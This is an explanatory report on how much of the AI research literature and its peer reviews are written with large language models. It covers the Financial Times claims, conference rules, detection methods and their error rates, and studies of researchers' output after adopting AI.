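# AI-generated papers and peer reviews at AI conferences and in scientific publishing

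## What did the Financial Times report, and how does AI research get published?

Artificial intelligence research, like other sciences, relies on peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and judge whether it is sound and new before a conference or journal publishes it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, authors have been able to generate some or all of a paper with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Reviewers can generate their reviews the same way. Much of this use does no harm, and some of it helps. But conferences have also received papers whose authors never checked what the software produced, and reviews from people who may not have read the paper. Biomedical journals have had similar problems, as well as outright fraud.

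### The article and its claims

At the start of February 2026, Melissa Heikkilä reported in the Financial Times that low-quality AI-generated papers and reviews were overwhelming AI conferences, which had begun to restrict the use of LLMs. MEXC's detailed summary of the article, *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), includes remarks by four people from the field.

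Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, saw "a little bit of irony" in the enthusiasm for bringing AI into other fields when its widespread use had put AI research itself through a "chaotic experience". If researchers publish papers that are just wrong, asked Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the same university, "why should society trust us as scientists?" Farid also said that companies that train LLMs on scientific papers have a commercial reason to want to know which papers people wrote, because too much synthetic text in the training data can degrade a model.

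Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, chairs the computer science section of arXiv, the open repository where AI researchers post their papers. He named made-up references and incorrect figures as common warning signs, and said that arXiv can temporarily ban the authors responsible. He also said that the writing in papers from China has improved, probably because their authors use LLMs to make their English clearer. Kevin Weil, head of science at OpenAI, which makes LLMs, said AI could be "a massive accelerator" but added, "you have to check it. It doesn't absolve you from rigour."

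The article's factual claims mostly concern two conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). With the person or body behind each, they are:

- Up to 22 percent of computer science papers showed signs of LLM use (a Stanford University study).
- AI wrote 21 percent of ICLR's peer reviews in full and had some part in more than half (Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, meaning software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a passage).
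- In 9 percent of the papers submitted to ICLR, AI produced more than half of the content (Pangram again).
- One ICLR paper ranked in the top 17 percent by score although reviewers suspected that AI had generated it (ICLR's reviewers).
- Fifty NeurIPS papers contained more than 100 AI-made errors (GPTZero, another detection company).
- ICLR will reject papers that hide extensive LLM use, and may penalise reviewers who hand in poor AI-written reviews (ICLR's own rules).
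- NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and one author submitted over 100 papers in a single year (the summary names no source for either).
- Uploads to arXiv rose sharply (Dietterich).
- LLMs can collapse into nonsense after training on uncurated synthetic text (unnamed earlier studies).

The Stanford figure needs the largest correction because it is a share of sentences, not papers. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that LLMs had substantially altered 22.5 percent of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. The two measures are easy to confuse because their own summary refers loosely to "computer science papers (up to 22%)". The share of papers with at least some LLM text is probably higher, because few authors would have a model rewrite every sentence.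 The estimate was also well over a year old when the Financial Times article appeared.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published on 18 November 2025, covers reviews written that autumn for the 2026 conference. The news report *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) confirms that the reviews were for the conference due to meet in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. MEXC's summary places Pangram's figures at the conference "in 2025", which had already taken place. It also suggests that more than half of the reviewers used AI only for tasks like editing, but Emi's "over half" includes the 21 percent of reviews that AI wrote completely.

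The errors at NeurIPS were fabricated references, meaning citations to works that do not exist. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported that they appeared in accepted papers, so they had got past the reviewers. The high-scoring ICLR paper and the author with 100 submissions are single cases, so they are evidence that such things can happen but not of how often.

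Few conferences banned LLMs outright, so "restrict" also needs to be read with care. The program chairs of ICLR, who run paper selection and set its rules, acknowledged that LLMs can speed up and improve research. They let authors use LLMs for drafting if the authors disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The rejections in the Financial Times article were of papers whose authors broke those conditions. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers and authors choose between a policy that forbids LLMs in reviewing and one that permits some use. NeurIPS told its reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM, as part of their duty of confidentiality. The nearest thing to a ban on authors' use came in 2023, when ICML prohibited LLM-generated text in papers unless it was part of the experiment. ICLR has continued to rely on disclosure. It still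 permits limited AI help with reviews, but reviewers who use it must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves.

### How a paper gets published

Most AI papers first appear as preprints, posted publicly on sites such as arXiv before or without peer review. Other researchers read and cite them immediately. Bucknell University's *Beyond Prompting* (2026) gives the example of a new paper with 30 sources, many of which had not been reviewed when they were cited. The new paper is also a preprint, and other preprints cite it within weeks. A careless paper can therefore enter the literature without peer review.

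AI research gets formal recognition mainly through conferences. Computer scientists send full-length papers to conferences, which review them, reject most and publish the rest in permanent proceedings. In most other sciences, researchers discuss work in progress at conferences and publish finished papers in journals. Computer scientists favour conferences in large part for their speed. Bucknell University puts traditional peer review at 6 to 18 months, in a field that changes within weeks, while a conference has to decide by a fixed date. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Bucknell University estimates that top conferences accept at most roughly 20 to 25 percent of submissions. An acceptance counts towards jobs and promotions much as a paper in a leading journal does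 for a biologist. The field also has journals, but they publish fewer of its papers.

A conference's name on a paper can also mean less than it seems to, because many small workshops meet alongside the main event. In *How One Oxford Student Used AI to Commit Academic Misconduct*, msukhareva explains that these workshops accept a much larger share of submissions and sometimes require only an abstract. They give researchers a place to present niche topics, but they also make it easier for an author to build up a long list of publications.

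At a typical main conference, authors upload their paper by a deadline, usually with their names removed, to a website such as OpenReview. The organisers check it against the formal rules and, if it fails, reject it without judging its scientific merit, which is called a desk rejection. The reason may have nothing to do with the paper itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers because reciprocal reviewers connected with them had used LLMs after agreeing not to. Reciprocal reviewers are authors who must review other submissions as a condition of submitting their own.

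Papers that pass the check go to several reviewers, who are anonymous volunteers. Each writes an assessment of the paper's strengths and weaknesses and gives it a score. ICLR 2026 had 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, or nearly four per paper. The authors then answer the criticisms, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, reads the whole exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection in a short "meta-review". The program chairs make the final decision. Researchers present their accepted papers at the conference, and commonly revise rejected ones and submit them to the next conference, so several sets of reviewers may assess the same paper. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews online, which allowed Pangram to scan them.

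Reviewers in this system mostly trust authors to report their work truthfully. They judge whether the argument is coherent and whether the experiments support it, but they seldom rerun the experiments or check every reference. Their time is also scarce. Raphael Wimmer took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had not performed, using OpenAI's writing tool Prism, according to a report by Elizabeth Gibney quoted in dshr (2026). If someone had submitted a paper like that to ICLR, four reviewers and an area chair could have spent hours on it.

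### Which uses of AI are slop

That imbalance is close to what people mean by "slop". People have used the word for AI output since at least 2022, according to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected a definition of slop as "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". Kovanovic, in *How the rise of AI slop is changing academic research writing*, similarly describes it as low-quality AI output made with minimal or no human effort. In scientific publishing, slop is material that people generate with AI in quantity and with little care or checking. The word is a judgement on quality, so work is not slop just because someone used AI to produce it.

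A researcher in Beijing might do the experiments, write the paper in serviceable English, and then ask an LLM to make the sentences read better. This is language polishing, the use that Dietterich had in mind. The ideas, the data and the months of work are the researcher's own, and reviewers may save time because they no longer have to guess what a sentence means. Language polishing seems to be common. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* reports that AI use is more frequent in countries with fewer English speakers, and the Stanford researchers suggest this may reflect the dominance of English in science.

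An author can also have an LLM write the draft. For example, a researcher might give an LLM an outline and a table of results and ask it for an introduction and a discussion. The researcher then compares every number with the data, opens every reference and rewrites whatever is wrong. ICLR's rules allowed this if the author disclosed it. The LLM wrote most of the sentences, but the paper is not slop, because a person who understands the work takes responsibility for each of them and has done the checking that readers would otherwise have to do. The paper can still be dull or mistaken, as papers could be before LLMs.

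The case is different when authors do not check the work. The fabricated references at NeurIPS are the plainest example, since an author who had looked for the cited works would have found that they did not exist. One bad reference does not prove that a paper's results are wrong, but it raises the question of what else the author did not read. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes a more thorough failure at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. An editor asked authors basic questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract, and the authors could not answer. They may not have meant to deceive anyone, and may even have believed that the papers were good, but they had left the checking to someone else.

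arXiv draws its line at the same place. As FlowingData (2026) reports, Dietterich explained in May 2026 that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however the authors generated them. arXiv still allows authors to use AI, but those who submit slop face a one-year ban.

Fraudsters also publish papers under the names of researchers who did not write them. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received a Google Scholar alert about a new paper under his name that he had not written. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) retells the case from an investigation by Times Higher Education. Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web domain, which told him the article was gone. It was still online under another person's name, and two days later it appeared under a third. A sister journal with the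 same editors had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell. Based on the text and references, Said concluded that AI had generated the paper in his name, and called it slop.

Here both "fraud" and "slop" apply, but one can occur without the other. A scientist who invents a data set by hand and writes it up carefully commits fraud without producing slop. Some cases are hard to classify from the outside. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes "ghost" researchers in the academic record, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Such names could come from a person committing fraud or from an LLM whose user did not read the output.

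Detectors cannot answer such questions because they estimate how a text was produced, not what its author did with it afterwards. A draft that someone spent a week verifying may get the same score as one that nobody read.

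## How much of the literature is written with AI, and how is it measured?

Researchers rarely see papers being written, so they have to infer the use of LLMs from the finished text. LLMs favour certain words and phrases, and statistical methods can use this preference to estimate how much AI text a large collection of papers contains, without judging any individual paper. Detectors like Pangram and GPTZero score each document separately. News reports often quote both kinds of figure together, but only a detector's score can lead to an accusation against a particular author.

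### Estimating the share of AI text

The Stanford figure in the Financial Times article comes from a method that Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) first applied to peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. They had noticed that reviewers suddenly started using certain adjectives more often. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable".

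The method starts with two collections of reviews. People wrote the first before ChatGPT existed. An LLM writes the second, working from the papers and the conference's reviewing instructions. For each adjective, leaving out technical terms, the researchers count the share of sentences that contain it in each collection. The counts give them the probability of any sentence under human authorship, P, and under AI authorship, Q. Each probability is a product with one factor per adjective: the adjective's frequency if the sentence contains it, and one minus that frequency if it does not. The researchers then treat a new body of text as a mixture:

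(1 − α)P + αQ

Here α is the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially altered. The researchers choose the α that makes the new sentences, taken together, most probable, by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences x.

In an invented example, the word "intricate" occurs in 2 percent of human sentences, 12 percent of AI sentences, and 4 of 100 new sentences. If an LLM produced a fraction α of the new sentences, 2 + 10α percent of them should contain the word. This equals 4 percent when α is 0.2, so the best estimate is that an LLM produced a fifth of the sentences. The estimate is weak because the sum of logarithms is −16.8 at α = 0.2 and −17.6 at both α = 0 and α = 0.5, which means the data are only about twice as probable at 0.2 as with no AI text. With 400 occurrences in 10,000 sentences, the best estimate would still be 0.2, but the gap would grow from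 0.8 to about 80, which would nearly rule out the other two values. Using many adjectives at once helps, but the method still works much better on a whole literature than on a single paper.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, and the estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true values. α barely rose when ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar, but the method did count a review as AI text when an LLM had expanded it from a reviewer's outline. So α mostly excludes light editing, but it does not show whether the judgements in a review came from the LLM or from a person whose notes it wrote out.

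Q is the weak point, because researchers have to guess which LLMs authors use and how they prompt them. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) cite two mixture estimates for computer science abstracts posted on arXiv in early 2024, 35 percent from Geng and Trotta and 18 percent from Liang's group. A month's difference in the data cannot explain a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from the choice of models and prompts.

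### Counting excess words

Another way to estimate the share needs no AI-written samples. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) looked for words that became much more common in abstracts after ChatGPT appeared than earlier years would suggest. It identified 379 such marker words, including showy ones like "delves" and plain ones like "these" and "potential".

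Holzwarth and colleagues work through the case of "these". They fitted a straight line to the share of biomedical abstracts that contained the word from 2018 to 2022. Extended to December 2025, the line predicts 33 percent. The actual share was 50 percent. The excess of 17 points is already a lower bound on LLM use, but it is too low, because it leaves out LLM-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. If β is the share of abstracts that authors wrote with some LLM help, the observed frequency q is

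q = (1 − β)p(human) + βp(LLM)

and therefore

β = (q − p(human)) / (p(LLM) − p(human)).

Nobody can observe p(LLM), the frequency of the word in LLM-assisted abstracts, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β, 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent.

This would be the true share only if every LLM-assisted abstract contained "these". For a closer estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues count abstracts that contain at least one word from a larger set of markers. Many LLM-assisted abstracts contain no rare markers, so the 200 rarest gave a lower bound of only 11 percent. Very common words appear in nearly every human abstract too, so including them makes the estimate unstable. The best set lies between these extremes and raised the estimate for the same month to 68 percent. Earlier studies that reported only the raw excess therefore greatly underestimated LLM use.

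In a simulation with 100,000 documents a year, the improved method came within 2 percentage points of the true share. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies directly. With real papers, researchers must assume that human writing would have followed its earlier trend for three years after ChatGPT's release, which is the assumption most likely to fail. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, which would inflate the estimate. Authors may also delete words that have become known as signs of AI writing. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some LLM-associated terms declined between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising. A fixed list of words will probably detect less AI text over time, as authors' habits and models' output change.

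### Scoring individual papers

A detector such as Pangram is an AI model trained on human texts and AI-written counterparts to estimate the probability that a passage contains AI text. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026), by the track's chairs, describes how Pangram scores a paper. Pangram cuts the paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, gives each window a probability, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A 6,000-word paper might make 20 windows, and if Pangram flagged 12 of them, the score would be 60 percent.

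A score of 100 percent thus means that every window passed the threshold. A person may still have written some of the sentences in each window. Pangram's estimated probability for a window may also be well below 100 percent, because a window with a probability of 0.76 counts as much as one with 0.99.

Because a long window can hide a good deal of human writing, the chairs ran their submissions again with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 100 percent fell from 28.2 to 2.16 percent. The chairs' own control suggests that the lower figure should not be taken as a correction of the higher one. They had ChatGPT write ten position papers from start to finish, and all ten scored 100 percent with the default windows. With 100-word windows none did, although seven scored at least 90 percent. With 50-word windows the average score was 61.8 percent. Short windows give the detector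 less evidence, so it misses some AI text in almost any paper, and a perfect score becomes nearly impossible. The share of submissions scoring at least 50 percent changed much less, from 70.5 to 62.3 percent, so it is the safer figure to compare.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. Emi reports Pangram's own figures as 1 in 10,000 for documents in general and 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers. The few outside checks are broadly consistent with these figures. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* describes a test on 278 student responses from before ChatGPT, all of which Pangram rated as human. However, a sample of that size with no errors is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

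*Scanning for Pangram errors* describes a search for false positives that found none. Every "AI" verdict came from made-up text that Mistral's software had added while digitising a book. Emi used software from the same company to extract the text of the ICLR papers, because an ordinary PDF reader mishandled line numbers, images and tables. A made-up table would be a small part of a long paper, so such errors probably had little effect on the overall results, but they could matter to an author whose paper was near a threshold.

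Even a detector with a low false positive rate can wrongly flag many reviews at a large conference. If people had written all of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag 76 of them, and a rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 760. The share of flagged reviews that people wrote also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose LLMs wrote 1 percent of the reviews, or 760, and the detector catches 98 percent of these, or 745. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags 752 of the 75,240 human reviews, so about half of the flagged reviews are human-written. With a rate of 0.1 percent, about one in eleven is. If LLMs wrote 20 percent of the reviews, only about 4 percent of the flagged reviews would be human-written, even with a false positive rate of 1 percent. That rate adds at most one percentage point to an estimate of the overall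 share of AI-written reviews.

All this arithmetic assumes that a text is either human or AI. Many are a mixture, and Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on such cases. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written, and had several LLMs produce new versions. Some versions came from the paper and the reviewing guidelines alone. For others, the LLM expanded the main points of a human review, or only polished the reviewer's grammar, flow and clarity. The full set held 50,156 reviews. For the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, this is the percentage of each type that the detectors classed as AI-generated:

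| Detector | LLM wrote the review | LLM expanded human points | LLM polished a human review | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, are much better at detecting AI reviews than the three free ones. But they also flag as AI-generated about 3 percent of human reviews polished with an LLM, which is a permitted use. If all 76,000 ICLR reviews had been human drafts polished this way, more than 2,000 would have been falsely flagged. The rate varies with the LLM used. Pangram flagged 0.5 percent of the reviews polished with GPT-5 and 5.5 percent of those polished with a Qwen model.

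Reviewers can also accidentally raise their own risk of being flagged. If they give the LLM the paper as well as their draft, set a generous word limit, or forget to tell it to preserve the content, it may add new points. Pangram classed around 20 percent of such reviews as AI. Using a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to evade detection, can also increase the risk. It cut Pangram's detection of fully AI-generated reviews from 100 to 44.6 percent, but it raised the share of merely LLM-polished reviews that GPTZero flagged from 3 to 65.6 percent.

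To my mind the second column matters most for estimates of prevalence.

When an LLM expanded a person's own points, Pangram classed more than 90 percent of the resulting texts as AI rather than mixed. A count of "fully AI-generated" texts may therefore include many whose substance came from a person. Saha and colleagues suspect that this is true of the 21 percent of ICLR reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

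The results do not carry over directly to papers. A 350-word review mostly fits into one window, while a paper fills many. If Pangram had a 3 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of 20 polished windows, and the errors were independent, the chance of flagging half of them would be about one in ten billion. But the errors may not be independent, because an author whose style resembles an LLM's in one window probably writes the same way in the next. Saha and colleagues had no data on how strong that effect is. The NeurIPS chairs ran a small test with 100-word passages from ten papers that predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them after an LLM had proofread or lightly edited them, but a detector with a 3 percent error rate would also flag none of ten passages about three times in four.

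### What the estimates show for computer science

The broadest estimate is still the Stanford study of August 2025, in which Liang and colleagues applied the mixture method to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. For computer science abstracts, α rose from 2.4 percent in November 2022 to 22.5 percent, the source of the Financial Times figure. For introductions, it reached 19.6 percent. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the 2.4 percent is mostly error and suggests how far off the 22.5 percent might be. Authors used LLMs less in methods and experiments sections, where they have to report what they did.

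The share was lower in other fields, reaching 18.0 percent of abstract sentences in electrical engineering and 7.7 percent in mathematics. Kobak's group likewise found its highest lower bounds, about 20 percent, in computational fields. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) collected estimates for all sciences in 2024 that range from 7 to 16 percent, though several are lower bounds.

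Pangram's autumn 2025 scan of the ICLR 2026 submissions gives shares of papers instead. Emi classed 61 percent as mostly human-written. Another 9 percent had more than half AI text, including "several hundred" papers that were fully AI-generated. The NeurIPS chairs put the fully AI-generated share at 1 percent, which would be about 190 papers. They describe it as a share of accepted papers, but Pangram scanned the submissions. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because ICLR had removed some fully AI-generated papers before the scan.

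By the following spring, figures elsewhere were much higher. The NeurIPS chairs compared their Position Paper Track, for papers that argue for a viewpoint, with samples from the Evaluations and Datasets track (called Datasets and Benchmarks in 2025). They used accepted papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, as a control. The table shows the percentage of papers at or above each Pangram score, with the default windows.

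| Papers | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Position Papers 2025 | 28.5 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 536 |
| NeurIPS Position Papers 2026 | 70.5 | 42.7 | 28.2 | 971 |
| NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks 2025 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 996 |
| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets 2026 | 43.7 | 9.3 | 2.1 | 996 |
| FAccT 2022 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 159 |
| FAccT 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 204 |

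The rise in Evaluations and Datasets, from 5.6 to 43.7 percent in a year, is the best evidence here that LLM drafting has become common in AI research. The chairs compared the same track with the same tool, and the tool flagged nothing in the 2022 papers, so false positives cannot explain a rise that large. Heavier polishing might explain some of it. The Position Paper Track had the higher figures even though its 2026 rules required people to write the papers themselves, and the chairs used the scores to enforce that rule. Opinion papers are mostly continuous prose and need no experiments, which may make them easier to generate. The low figures for FAccT are less informative than they look because they cover only accepted papers.

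### One workshop's submissions

The program chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop could compare the AI text in each paper with what happened to the paper. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The workshop's three meetings, held at the larger conferences ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026, drew 143, 320 and 801 submissions. The chairs are specialists in the subject, but they often read a 2026 abstract three times and still did not know what it claimed.

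They ran every submission and review from all three meetings through Pangram, using the same 0.75 threshold as the NeurIPS chairs, and grouped the papers by the share of their text that it flagged. AI text became more common with each meeting. In 2026, the papers with the most AI text had a much lower acceptance rate than those that looked human-written. Among the spotlight papers, which the workshop selected as its best, more than 90 percent had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Rejected papers had more AI text, and the tiers in between followed the same pattern.

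Part of this pattern follows from how the chairs selected papers. Before review, they used Pangram to flag abstracts with heavy AI text and another check to flag fabricated references. They then read the flagged papers and desk-rejected 59 whose abstracts were incomprehensible or whose citations were egregiously false. Desk-rejected papers would therefore have high AI-text scores even if AI text were unrelated to quality. The difference between spotlights and ordinary rejections is harder to dismiss, although reviewers who recognised an LLM's style may have marked a paper down for it.

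AI text was also more common in single-author papers and in papers whose first author had led several submissions. Both groups had grown. Single-author papers rose from 9 percent of submissions in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026, and one person was first author on six submissions. Pangram flagged the full text of 17 percent of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated, and these reviews were more favorable to AI-heavy papers than human-written reviews were. The chairs asked for permission to publish high-scoring abstracts as examples, and nearly all the authors refused.

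### Why the figures disagree

Two estimates for ICLR differ widely. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) applied the Stanford method to individual papers and found an α above 15 percent in only 3.31 percent of those at ICLR 2025, the latest edition they covered. Pangram found that 9 percent of papers at the next year's conference had more than half AI text, although its threshold was much stricter. Authors had another year to take up LLMs, which explains some of the difference. Sharma and colleagues also built their AI vocabulary from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed text from Claude or Gemini.

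Their result is even harder to reconcile with the Stanford study, which found that LLMs had altered more than a fifth of the sentences in computer science abstracts at about the time authors were writing their ICLR 2025 papers. Sharma and colleagues scored full papers, which include the methods and experiments that authors more often write themselves. That probably lowers their figure but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

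Detectors also disagree about text that an LLM has edited. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compares two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards. MELD flagged 37.1 percent and GigaCheck 14.3 percent. Their agreement was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They probably differ because MELD flags polished human reviews more often. When an LLM polished 2,100 older human reviews and kept every point, MELD flagged 39.5 percent of them and GigaCheck 7.7 percent. Neither detector is simply wrong, since an LLM did edit those reviews, but the two would give very different estimates of how many reviews an LLM wrote.

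Surveys do not settle the question either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that 77.5 percent of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers under a ban on LLMs reported no use, while the detector Pangram rated only 52.2 percent of the reviews under that ban as human-written. Some reviewers may not have admitted breaking the rule, the detector may have made mistakes, and those who answered the survey may have been more honest than the rest.

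None of these figures measures quality. Emi did find that ICLR submissions with more AI text received worse reviews, and Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers an average of 4.15, against 5.12 for the others. But authors with weak results or little experience may use LLMs more, and their papers might have scored badly anyway. A detector can also miss AI's largest contribution to a paper. If an AI agent designs and runs every experiment and a researcher writes up the results by hand, Pangram should give the paper a score of zero.

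## Do researchers who adopt AI publish more, and is the work as good?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how LLMs affect researchers' output. It estimated that authors who began writing with LLMs posted about a third more preprints on arXiv and over half more on two other servers. It also found that complex, polished prose had been a mild sign of a good paper, but became a mild sign of a weak one in papers written with an LLM's help. Critics have since shown that the method exaggerates the rise in output, and the two sides still disagree about how much of the rise is real.

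### How the study compared authors

The data cover January 2018 to June 2024 and include 1.2 million preprints on arXiv, 221,000 on the biology server bioRxiv, and 676,000 on SSRN, which serves the social sciences, law and the humanities. The main analysis leaves out arXiv's core AI categories because the field's rapid growth could have been mistaken for an effect of LLMs. The main figures therefore describe physicists and biologists better than the people who submit to NeurIPS. With the AI papers included, the arXiv estimate rises from 36.2 to 47.6 percent, still well short of the doubling in NeurIPS submissions since 2020.

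To find out when each author started using an LLM, Kusumegi and colleagues applied the Stanford mixture method to individual abstracts, using GPT-3.5's rewrites of 2022 abstracts as the AI samples. A preprint posted after ChatGPT's release counted as LLM-assisted if its α, the share of AI-altered sentences, was above 0.1. Every listed author counted as an adopter from the month of their first such preprint. Many of these classifications must be wrong, because an abstract has only a handful of sentences.

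The analysis tracked 168,553 authors month by month from January 2022, each with at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. The comparison group consisted of authors with no LLM-assisted preprints by June 2024, who were assigned random adoption dates. For example, if adopters went from 0.20 to 0.26 preprints a month (up 30 percent) while the comparison group went from 0.20 to 0.19 (down 5 percent), the estimated effect would be 1.30/0.95, a 37 percent increase. This difference-in-differences design compares authors with their own past, so a consistently high output does not by itself inflate the result.

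After adopting AI, researchers posted an estimated 36.2 percent more preprints on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN. In a simpler model, the increase was 0.83 preprints a year on arXiv (from an average of 2.38 in 2022), 0.66 on bioRxiv (from 1.65) and 0.55 on SSRN (from 1.83). Output rose in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors. Estimates by author group ranged from 23.7 to 89.3 percent and were highest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions.

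Kusumegi and colleagues state that they did not establish cause and effect. An author may start using an LLM because they already have three papers to finish, in which case the productive period came first. However, the detector probably misses authors who edit LLM text heavily, so they are counted in the comparison group. If LLMs raise their output too, the estimated effect is too small.

### The problem with dating adoption

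The rule for dating adoption creates an error of its own, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, demonstrated. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of the n papers an author posts in a month is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This chance grows with n, so the month of adoption tends to be a busy one, which is why the original study left it out of its overall estimates. But the month before adoption is also unusual. By definition it contains no flagged paper, and such months tend to have few papers of any kind. The study measured later output against that month, so a return to normal looked like an increase.

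If an author's monthly output varies randomly around a fixed average μ (following a Poisson distribution), expected output is μ(1 − p) in the month before adoption and μ in the months after it. With p = 0.2, this error makes output appear to rise by 25 percent even though the author's habits have not changed.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output did not depend on LLMs. The study's method found a statistically significant rise in 99.8 percent of cases, compared with 4.9 percent when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with flags unrelated to LLMs, or moved the whole analysis to a period before ChatGPT. The table shows their average estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages.

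| What counted as "adoption" | Apparent rise in output (%) |
|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the LLM detector | 43 |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45 |
| First paper flagged at random | 35 |
| First abstract flagged by the LLM detector, 2020–2022 | 12 |

So authors who "adopted" the word "data" appeared to gain as much as those who adopted LLMs. Renault and colleagues conclude that the published pattern would have appeared whether or not LLMs had an effect. The journal PNAS has since published their criticism, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

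Most of the original study's checks cannot resolve this objection. Kusumegi and colleagues tried GPTZero as a second detector, used introductions instead of abstracts, and counted only first and last authors as adopters, but each time they still dated adoption by the first flagged paper. When they raised the threshold for α from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimate fell from 36.2 to 20.1 percent on arXiv and from 52.9 to 15.8 percent on bioRxiv. They attributed the drop to the stricter threshold missing early adopters, but the critics' formula also predicts it, because a stricter threshold flags fewer papers and so produces a smaller error.

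In August 2026, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the error is real and tried to measure it by flagging papers at random at the detector's own rate, 14.7 percent. Output after adoption was about 13 percent higher with the real detector than with the random flags. On a logarithmic scale, that is a third of the rise the critics had reproduced, so the way adoption is dated could account for the other two thirds. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that a third is too low. Real adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the randomly flagged authors as chance would predict, so if LLMs do raise output, some of the increase also appears with the random flags.

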